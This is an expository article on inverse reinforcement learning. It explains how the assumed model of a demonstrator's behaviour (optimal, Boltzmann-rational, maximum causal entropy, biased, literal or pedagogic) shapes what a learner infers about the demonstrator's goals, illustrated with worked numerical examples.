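# Inferring what people want from demonstrations when it is uncertain how they act

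## What is being inferred, and why a model of the demonstrator is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. A program (the learner) watches a person (the demonstrator) drive a car or sort parts, and looks for the goal that would explain the behaviour. To infer the goal, the learner needs a rule for how people with a given goal act. The behaviour doesn't supply this rule, so the learner has to start with one.

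Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give a simple example. An autonomous car is following a human-driven car, and the human slows down. The human may want the autonomous car to slow down too, or to pass. The deceleration is the same either way, so a better sensor would not help. To choose between the two readings, the autonomous car needs an assumption about how this driver's wishes affect their braking.

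Control engineers know a version of this problem as inverse optimal control, which means recovering a cost function that makes a given controller optimal or nearly so. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) traces that version to Kalman in 1964. Economists and psychologists have the related idea of revealed preference. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. These inputs don't include how the agent chooses, but the definition already assumes a particular rule by saying that the agent "is optimising" a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Russell, 2000) took up this definition, characterised all the reward functions for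 which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms from the result.

### Rewards, policies and values

Most work in the field describes the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (usually called states), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next situation given only the current situation and action. A reward function R gives each step of behaviour a number for how much the demonstrator values it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation.

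The remaining piece is the action value, Q(x, u): the total discounted reward that a person can expect after taking action u in situation x. The figure depends on what the person does afterwards, and the usual convention is to assume the best possible continuation:

Q(x, u) = E[ R(x, u, x′) + γ · max Q(x′, u′) ]

Here x′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions u′ available there, and E averages over the transition probabilities. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action available next.

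Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given R. In practice the learner does not have the whole policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of NGSIM, a set of recordings of real traffic. Such data show what drivers did in the situations that arose, but not what they would have done in others.

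### Bayes' rule for goals

Let θ stand for the goal that the learner is after. Before seeing anything, the learner has a prior belief, a probability for each candidate θ. Each observed action then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(u | x; θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the learner rescales the results so that they add up to one. The last factor is the probability that a person with goal θ would take action u in situation x. The behaviour enters the calculation only through this factor, which is a demonstrator model, a rule that maps each goal to a policy. Methods described as having no demonstrator model usually contain an implicit one.

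An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the learner's assumption about how the driver ahead acts. Suppose that drivers who lead by example brake 90% of the time when they want the follower to slow, and 10% of the time when they want it to pass. Drivers who make room do the reverse. The learner initially considers the two goals equally likely, then sees the car ahead brake. Its belief that the driver wants it to slow rises from 50% to 90% if it assumes the driver leads by example, but falls to 10% if it assumes the driver makes room. Seeing the driver brake again makes the learner more confident in the goal it has inferred, even if its assumption is wrong. After five independent brakings, the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favor of slowing under the first assumption, and in favor of passing under the second.

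Losey and O'Malley write the demonstrator model as

π(u | x, θ, φ)

where φ, which they call the teaching strategy, records which way of acting this particular person follows. A learner that does not know φ can fix a value, average over several, or infer φ along with θ.

The goal need not be a reward function. In another example from Losey and O'Malley, a person and a robot sort screws into short and long. The person teaches the robot θ, the maximum length of a short screw, by pointing to one short screw at a time. Some people might point to the longest screw that still counts as short, with a little noise. Their model makes the probability of choosing a screw of length u proportional to exp(−½|θ − u|). Other people might pick any short screw at random, with a small allowance for error. If a person of the first kind points to a 3-centimetre screw, θ is probably close to 3 centimetres. If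 the person is of the second kind, θ is unlikely to be below 3 centimetres but could be well above it. The robot could therefore reasonably sort the remaining screws in two quite different ways, depending on which kind of person it assumes is teaching it.

### The three standard models

Nearly all algorithms in the field use one of three demonstrator models. The simplest is optimality, which Ng and Russell assumed in 2000. The person takes only actions of the highest value:

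π(u | x, θ) > 0 only if Q(x, u; θ) = max Q(x, u′; θ)

The notation Q(x, u; θ) shows that the values depend on the goal θ. The model does not specify how the person chooses between actions that tie. It is a poor likelihood because it assigns probability zero to any action short of the best. If the person makes a single mistake, Bayes' rule gives the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

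Boltzmann rationality softens this. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proposed that better actions should be exponentially more likely:

π(u | x, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; θ))

The sum runs over all the actions available in x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the model approaches optimal choice. Ramachandran and Amir describe this parameter, which they write as α, as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose actions of high value. They also make two assumptions: the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of successive actions. A person who is still learning the task violates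 both assumptions.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, is due to Brian Ziebart and his colleagues. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a forerunner, and the 2010 paper adapted the idea to a world in which chance plays a part and people must act before they know how things will turn out. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

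E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(x, u, x′) + α H(π(x)) ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, H is the Shannon entropy of the policy in the current situation (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that results has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, with probability proportional to exp(Qsoft(x, u; θ)/α), but it uses a different action value:

Qsoft(x, u) = E[ R(x, u, x′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qsoft(x′, u′)/α) ]

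The expression α log Σ exp(·/α) is a softened maximum. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, replacing it with an ordinary maximum turns the formula into the one for Q above.

The two noisy models look alike, but they value actions differently. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as though every later choice will be perfect, whereas under maximum causal entropy a situation is worth more if it leaves several good options open. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork where the left road leads to a second fork with two equally good routes home, and the right road leads to a single route that is just as good. With no discounting, the Boltzmann model gives each road a probability of one half. Maximum causal entropy gives left two thirds, whatever the value of α, because two of the three good routes lie that way. If a real traveller goes left two times in three, a learner using the Boltzmann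 model concludes that something on the left appeals to her, while a learner using maximum causal entropy concludes that she values the three routes equally.

Ziebart and colleagues derived their model of how people act from a statistical principle rather than from psychology. Among all the policies that match the averages seen in the demonstrations, they choose the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. They proved that this choice has the smallest worst-case error in predicting the actions, as measured by log-loss. This is a good reason to use the model for prediction, but a weaker reason to read the fitted reward as the person's wishes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) offers a psychological defence, comparing a direct train with a route that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection.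 A person of limited abilities may well choose the direct train because that plan tolerates mistakes, and the entropy term roughly captures this reasoning.

There were also practical reasons to move away from strict optimality. Ziebart and colleagues generated five flights of a simulated helicopter, each 100 time steps long, by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. An earlier method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrated flight optimal, did badly on these data because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched them. The controller that Ziebart and colleagues built from the maximum causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called this model the most popular formulation at the time. All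 three models still belong to one family, since they amount to assuming that the person is noisily optimal, as Skalse and Abate put it in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023).

### How much one action tells

Even within a single model, the parameter's value determines how much the learner should update its beliefs. Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee, and the learner considers two possible goals. If the person prefers tea, tea has value 1 and coffee has value 0, and the values are reversed if the person prefers coffee. The learner initially gives each goal a 50% probability, then sees the person take tea.

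| | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of tea, if the person prefers tea | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| Probability of tea, if the person prefers coffee | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| Odds for "prefers tea" after one cup | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |

The odds are exp(β) to 1, so ten cups in a row at β = 0.5 supply as much evidence as one cup at β = 5. A learner that overestimates the person's reliability treats a whim as a settled preference, while underestimating it leaves the learner uncertain long after the choices have made the preference clear.

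When behaviour is mixed, the learner can become almost certain of a goal that fits the data badly. Suppose the person takes tea six times and coffee four times. The net evidence is two cups of tea, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of tea at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 5. Yet at β = 5, the probability that a tea-lover would take coffee exactly four times in ten is only about four in ten million. The data fit neither goal, but the update doesn't show this because Bayes' rule compares the candidate goals only with each other.

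### Several rewards for one policy, and a wrong model

Even with the right demonstrator model and unlimited data, the learner may be unable to single out the reward function. Russell remarked on this in 1998, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) repeats the point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

In the simplest case, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under Boltzmann rationality, doubling the rewards does change the policy, but halving β changes it back, so the learner can determine the scale only if it already knows β. The extreme case under optimality is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy is then optimal, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues note in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Ramachandran and Amir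 give a less trivial example, a small world in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, from which the chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator may value the first state for itself, or may be using it to reach either of the others. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, and this was their argument for reporting a probability distribution over rewards rather than one answer.

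Potential shaping is subtler. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward to

R′(x, u, x′) = R(x, u, x′) + γ Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

If γ = 0.9 and Φ is 5 at a bench halfway to the shops and 0 everywhere else, each step that ends at the bench earns an extra 4.5 and each step that starts there loses 5. The loss comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it to 4.5 and the two cancel. Under each of the three standard models, someone with reward R′, which seems to favour benches, behaves exactly like someone who does not care about them. This is because the change lowers the value of every action in a situation x by the same amount, Φ(x), so comparisons between actions stay the same.

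When an action's outcome is uncertain, reward can also be redistributed among the possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, if two outcomes are equally likely, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for both. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, if and only if some combination of this redistribution, positive scaling and potential shaping turns one into the other.

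Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that, for all three standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but can do damage when the environment changes. For example, the gamble just described might be offered alongside a safe option worth 7. At even odds, the gamble is worth 5 under both rewards, so both favor the safe option. If the chance of the good outcome rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 9 under the reward of 10 or 0, but still 5 under the flat reward. The first reward now favors the gamble and the second still favors the safe option, even though they agreed on everything the learner had seen. Cao and colleagues showed that, for models with an entropy term, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

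A wrong demonstrator model causes a different problem from having several rewards fit the same behaviour. The true reward always fits the behaviour under the right model, even if many others do too, but under a wrong model it may not fit, and the learner may become very confident in a different reward. Skalse and Abate mention a well-known example. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas a large body of behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards. Such a person may plan in the morning to study for an exam, then watch television in the evening. A learner that assumes a constant rate would most obviously conclude that the person cares more about television than about the exam, and seeing more such evenings will strengthen the error.

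Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to build a model free of such errors, except perhaps in some very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. This seems right, so the useful question is how wrong the model can be before the inferences drawn from it become unreliable.

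### Copying people and understanding them

The answer depends on what the inferred reward is for. Some researchers infer a reward function in order to imitate the demonstrator. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Copying the expert's turns fails at the first junction the expert never visited. If the robot instead learns a reward that favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route. Here the reward is used to generalise, and whether it matches what the expert actually wants is secondary.

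In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but still produces a policy that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by that unknown reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two values differ by at most ε for any such w, so the learner can match the expert without knowing which features the expert cared about.

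Other researchers want to learn what the person wants, in order to help or understand them, and this guarantee is of little use for that. Suppose a commuter has misread the timetable and takes the slow train every morning. If the demonstrator model leaves no room for false beliefs about timetables, it can lead to the inference that she likes slow trains. An imitator that makes this inference will still reproduce her journeys perfectly as long as the commute stays the same, because the errors in the reward and the model offset each other when the two are used together to predict her behaviour. An assistant that makes the same inference might book her a slow train in an unfamiliar city when she would have preferred a fast one. It acts on the inferred reward without the model, so nothing offsets the error.

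## Assuming one model of the demonstrator

The simplest way to handle uncertainty about how a person acts is to choose one demonstrator model in advance and keep to it. The learner fixes the strategy parameter at a single value φ₀ and updates only its beliefs about the goal:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π π(u | x, θ, φ₀)

The product runs over the observed actions. Here φ₀ is a point estimate, because the learner treats it as certain, whether the designer picked it by convention or fitted it to data.

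A designer can use a single model φ₀ without believing it is exactly right. Doing so saves computation, because for each candidate goal the learner must work out what a person with that goal would do, which usually means solving a planning problem, and every further demonstrator model adds to that work. A single model is also easy to inspect. For instance, at β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 takes the worse one 12% of the time. A designer can compare that figure with how often real users make such mistakes.

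A fixed model also stops the learner from explaining away surprising behaviour. Suppose a dinner guest keeps leaving the olives on her plate. A learner that can revise its model of how she acts can attribute this to absent-mindedness and go on believing that she likes olives. A learner committed to φ₀ must instead lower its belief that she likes them with each olive she leaves. If she really is absent-minded, the committed learner makes the wrong inference.

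### Two recent methods

The approach remains common. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a Boltzmann-rational expert with a single β and put their effort into the probability distribution over rewards. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir has to solve the planning problem many times as it tries out different rewards. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by starting from action values, since rearranging the definition of Q gives the reward in one step:

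R(x, u) = Q(x, u) − γ E[ max Q(x′, u′) ]

Computing the action values Q from the rewards R takes a long calculation. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the goal only through Q, so the learner can avoid this calculation by scoring candidate action values directly against the demonstrations and converting them to rewards afterwards. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with a measure of how the values vary together. The shortcut depends on the demonstrator model and would not work unchanged for a person whose choices follow something other than Q.

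In 100 random grids of 8 by 8 squares, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each from a simulated expert with β = 2. Its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward for 90.1% of the squares, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. The new method also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740. The experts in the grids and the Atari games were Boltzmann-rational, as the method assumes, so the 90.1% shows only that the computation is accurate when the model is right. Intervals inferred from people may not be as accurate.

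Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, apply the same rule to a much richer kind of goal. θ is a short computer program that takes a description of a scene and returns a task, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model proposes candidate programs after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then computes how sensible each demonstration would have been if a given program described what the person intended. For example, a detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if the person could have taken a more direct route.

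The demonstrator model has two layers. The person picks a plan, such as "pick up the mug, place it on the coaster", and then a particular movement that carries it out. Both choices are noisy, with separate rationality parameters β_plan and β_traj. The cost of a plan is

F = −(1/β_traj) log E[ exp(−β_traj × cost of the movement) ]

where the average runs over movements that the planner proposes for that plan, and impossible movements contribute zero. The person picks a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β_plan F). To see what this implies, set both parameters to 1 and suppose that one plan works for only one proposed movement in 100, at a cost of 1, while another works every time at a cost of 2. Their values of F are 5.6 and 2.0, so the model gives the reliable plan a probability of 97%, even though the other has the cheaper best case. This is a substantive assumption about people,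 and anyone who doubts it can see where it enters.

On four long tasks with a real robot arm, the method recovered the intended program 75% of the time from a single demonstration. In new scenes, the behaviour it planned achieved the person's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. When Zandonati and colleagues removed the scoring by rationality, none of the resulting programs matched the intention. A rough model of rational action was far better than none, but we can't tell from this comparison whether a different account of how people act would have done better. Zandonati and colleagues also concede that a fixed planner is often too rigid for robots working in the open world.

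### Calibrating the rationality parameter

Settling on the Boltzmann model still leaves β to choose. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, earlier work often omitted the parameter, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave it one heuristic value for every kind of feedback. They tried measuring it instead. The experimenter gives the person a known reward function r′, asks them to act on it, and finds the value that makes their choices c most probable:

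β̂ = argmax Σ log P(c | r′, β)

The learner then uses β̂ to infer rewards that it does not know.

Their simulations used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, where the reward depended on the colour a person landed on. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or stopped a robot partway along its route. Calibration used five responses for each of four known rewards, and the learner then inferred a new reward from five more responses. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward does as well as acting on the true one, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. With very noisy people, the fitted β gave much lower regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true β.

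Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks an option worth 2 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β̂), which is 37% at β̂ = 0.5 but 0.005% at β̂ = 5. A learner using the higher value therefore almost rules out the true reward after one mistake, whereas a low β̂ only makes the learner less certain.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β̂ is safe when the person is optimal, because the true reward then remains a maximum-likelihood answer at any β̂. Their proof shows only that the true reward ranks the chosen option at least as high as the alternatives. Another reward that favours the same option by a wider margin would make the choice more probable, so the true reward need not be a maximum-likelihood answer. Still, the true reward never predicts an optimal person's choice worse than chance,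 because such a person always picks an option that is at least as probable under that reward as any other. This helps explain the asymmetry, since there is no such guarantee when the person makes mistakes.

They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available, though two of their results qualify this. Underestimating β barely affected regret, but it did increase the error in the inferred reward values. That error matters more to someone who wants to know what the person values than to someone who only wants good behaviour in the same grid. A low value can also lead the learner to choose the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were careless demonstrators (β = 0.1) but careful at comparing routes (β = 10), and a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout lost accuracy because it chose its queries badly.

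Even when people are equally reliable at both tasks, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. A noisy demonstrator can make many uninformative moves, whereas a comparison can limit the person to two options that distinguish between the candidate rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested calibration on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Demonstrating was hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. For each person, they fitted β on four rewards and tested the inference on the fifth. Calibration improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the benefit was especially large when the learner chose which feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference to inference from comparisons (p = 0.34), which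 people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulations.

### Systematic biases

People also err in consistent directions, which the Boltzmann model does not describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discount the future too steeply (myopia), people who care about the most intense moment of an experience rather than the total (extremal bias), and people who overrate or underrate the chance of good outcomes (optimism or pessimism). The learner did not model these biases and could only adjust β.

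Fitting β worked better than one might expect when the simulated people were both myopic and extremal. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The margins of error are around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. In other settings the fitted β did much worse than the exact model, and when the people were optimistic, it did no better than β = 1.

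The difference arises partly because a β calibrated on known rewards does not always suit an unknown one. For myopic people, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever the reward, so the calibrated value still worked. For optimistic people, it varied from reward to reward, and at extreme settings no reward made the Boltzmann model fit their behaviour well. When myopia was severe, the model fitted the behaviour closely, but about equally well with every candidate reward, so the learner could not identify the right one.

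A person's bias need not make their preferences harder to infer, provided the learner knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who may or may not care about speed. A driver who plans far ahead behaves the same way in either case. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they want speed and otherwise merges and stays in lane, so a learner who knows the driver is short-sighted can infer the preference.

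Noise can help for a similar reason. Suppose a person values one option more than another, by either 0.1 or 2, and the learner wants to know which. An optimal person picks the better option every time in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 88% of the time if the gap is 2, so the learner can estimate the gap from repeated choices. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward, while certain biased behaviour carries as much as any behaviour could.

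To see how often this happens, they wrote each bias as a change to the equation that defines action values. For example, lowering the discount factor makes the simulated person short-sighted, and distorting the transition probabilities makes them optimistic. They generated 20 random environments with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and gave the learner the correct model of the bias. When the learner saw 30 steps, every type of bias they tried led to better inference than optimal behaviour at some setting, except a distorted sense of gains and losses based on Kahneman and Tversky's work. Optimism helped the most. Many other settings made inference worse, especially at the extremes, so the result shows only that bias can help in favourable conditions.

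Wrongly assuming that a person is rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. Chan and colleagues score a learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gives to the true reward. With two equally likely goals, a learner that ignores the behaviour scores 0.69, while one that misreads it and gives the true goal a probability of only 1% scores 4.6. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

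Taken with the calibration results, this suggests that the form of the model deserves as much attention as its parameter. Optimism was the most informative bias when the learner modelled it correctly, and the one that adjusting β did nothing to correct for. The two sets of simulations used different environments and strengths of bias, so the contrast is only suggestive. Both sets used simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an experimenter working with real people has no independent way to know the true reward and check the inference against it.

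### Literal and pedagogic demonstrators

The learner must also decide whether the person is only pursuing the goal or is trying to show it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. They use the same terms for robots, according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which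 assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero, because such a person would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unfounded if the person was only walking home. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person makes the milder mistake of learning too little.

Milli and Dragan proved that the ordering holds generally. They treat the exchange as a game in which person and robot receive the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let U(person, robot) be that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

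U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The proof follows from the definitions. The left inequality holds because a pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic person. The middle one holds because being pedagogic means helping a literal robot, so a pedagogic person does at least as well with that robot as a literal person would. The right one holds because a literal robot responds in the best possible way to a literal person. The proof requires only that the person does no worse by trying to teach than by not trying, so she need not teach perfectly.

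This means that the literal robot has the better worst case. It does not follow that the literal assumption is better on average, as these invented payoffs show:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 6 | 10 |
| Literal person | 5 | 4 |

The payoffs satisfy the theorem, but if half of all people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot averages 7 and the literal robot averages 5.5. The choice between the robots then depends on how common pedagogic people are and how well the robot's model describes them.

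Data from people support the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. The literal group earned points only for their own route. The pedagogic group knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the pedagogic group. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the pedagogic group, though that difference was not significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated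 teachers who followed the model exactly.

Part of the explanation is that people who set out to teach did so in different ways. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better description for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the supposed teachers were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in this simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

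A more accurate model of teachers, the obvious remedy, does not necessarily improve inference. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either alone, but the pedagogic robot inferred rewards no more accurately when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts actions worse infers goals better. People with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the two frequencies for goal B, which makes the data four times less probable. If the learner initially treats the two goals as equally likely, the second model recovers them more accurately. Only action 2 is ambiguous, and the swapped model gives B the higher probability when it occurs, which is right in two cases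 out of three.

The less accurate model infers goals better here because its error offsets an error in the learner's prior. The learner treated goals A and B as equally likely, but B was twice as common. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do better. Real learners also have wrong priors, so a designer who picks φ₀ for its predictive accuracy may not pick the best model for inference. Fitting the model directly to recover known goals would address this, but it is harder to compute.

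### People who differ from one another

The main objection to a single model is that people differ. In Milli and Dragan's teaching group, they differed even when given the same task and instructions. Estimates of how pedagogic each participant was fell roughly into two clusters, while a mixture fitted to the whole group was halfway between the literal and pedagogic models. The pedagogic robot reached 97% accuracy when Milli and Dragan simulated everyone at that average, but 90% when they simulated each person at their own estimated value. Averaging across people can therefore make a model look safer than it is for individuals.

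A defender of the single model can reply that the learner needs one model per person, and can calibrate φ for each. Ghosal and colleagues did this in their user study with only 20 responses of each type from each participant, and it improved inference from demonstrations. For a household robot or a driving assistant with a regular user, a short calibration session seems a small burden.

The reply assumes that people can adopt an assigned reward and will act on their own wishes with the same skill and biases. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to get people to adopt a calibration reward, and suggest developing methods that don't require it. The measurement is also specific to the task, since the participants who struggled to steer the marker were nearly perfect at comparing routes. Calibration can only adjust the parameters that the designer has included, so fitting β to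 an optimist still gives the wrong kind of model. After the session, the learner treats the fitted value as exact, even if it is based on few responses, whereas averaging over several values would preserve some of the uncertainty.

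## Averaging over several models of the demonstrator

A learner that doesn't know which strategy a person follows need not pick one. It can give each strategy φ a prior weight b₀(φ), and take the probability of an action under goal θ to be the weighted average of what the strategies predict:

P(u | x, θ) = ∫ π(u | x, θ, φ) b₀(φ) dφ

With a finite list of strategies, the integral is a sum. In Bayes' rule, the learner uses this average in place of the π(u | x, θ, φ₀) that a learner with a single model would use. This is prior averaging, and its weights b₀ stay the same however much of the person's behavior the learner observes.

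Joint inference updates them. The learner keeps a probability for every pair of goal and strategy, and after each action multiplies it by how well that pair predicted the action:

bₜ₊₁(θ, φ) ∝ bₜ(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ)

Summing over φ gives the belief about the goal. Since bₜ(θ, φ) is bₜ(θ) times bₜ(φ | θ), the sum works out as

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ bₜ(θ) × ∫ π(u | x, θ, φ) bₜ(φ | θ) dφ

This is prior averaging with bₜ(φ | θ), the current belief about the strategy if the goal is θ, in place of b₀(φ). That belief depends on the goal because the same behaviour can be evidence for different kinds of teacher under different goals.

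The point estimate is a special case of both rules. If b₀ puts all its weight on φ₀, the integral reduces to π(u | x, θ, φ₀). Updating then changes nothing, because a strategy that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Losey and O'Malley, who derived the rules in this form, describe prior averaging as the best fixed rule for a robot that knows how common each strategy is.

### Two screws, four answers

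A small version of the screw-sorting task shows how the rules differ. There are four screws, numbered by length from 1 to 4. Under goal A only screws 1 and 2 count as short, and under goal B all four do. A purposeful teacher shows the longest short screw with probability 0.9 and each of the other three screws with probability 1/30. A random teacher is equally likely to show any short screw. The learner starts by giving the two goals equal probability, and does the same for the two kinds of teacher if it considers both. The teacher shows screw 2, then screw 1.

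| Learner | Belief in A after screw 2 | Belief in A after screw 1 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a purposeful teacher | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Assumes a random teacher | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Prior averaging | 0.832 | 0.903 |
| Joint inference | 0.832 | 0.815 |

The two fixed learners differ on how strongly screw 2 favours goal A because they expect different demonstrations under goal B. A purposeful teacher with goal B would almost certainly have shown screw 4, so screw 2 favours A by 27 to 1. A random teacher shows screw 2 half the time under A and a quarter of the time under B, which favours A by only 2 to 1. Prior averaging gives screw 2 a probability of 0.7 under A and 0.142 under B, or odds of 4.9 to 1 for A. Joint inference gives the same odds because it still uses the prior weights on the two teachers when the first screw is shown.

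After screw 1, all four learners differ. The one that assumes a purposeful teacher treats the screw as a slip, equally likely under either goal, so its belief does not change. The one that assumes a random teacher updates by another 2 to 1 in favour of A. Prior averaging also updates in favour of A, by 1.9 to 1.

Under joint inference, the demonstration of screw 1 is slight evidence against A. After screw 2, the joint learner assigns a 64% probability to the teacher being purposeful if the goal is A, but only 12% if the goal is B. A purposeful teacher with goal A would probably have shown screw 2 again, so screw 1 is slightly less likely under A (20.0%) than under B (22.5%). After screw 1, the learner assigns a 91% probability to the teacher being random, and its probability for A is close to that of the learner that assumed a random teacher from the start.

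Prior averaging goes wrong because it treats each screw as if a new teacher from the population had chosen it. About 60% of the probability it gives to the two screws under A comes from the case where a purposeful teacher shows screw 2 and a random teacher shows screw 1, which can't happen when one person uses the same strategy for both.

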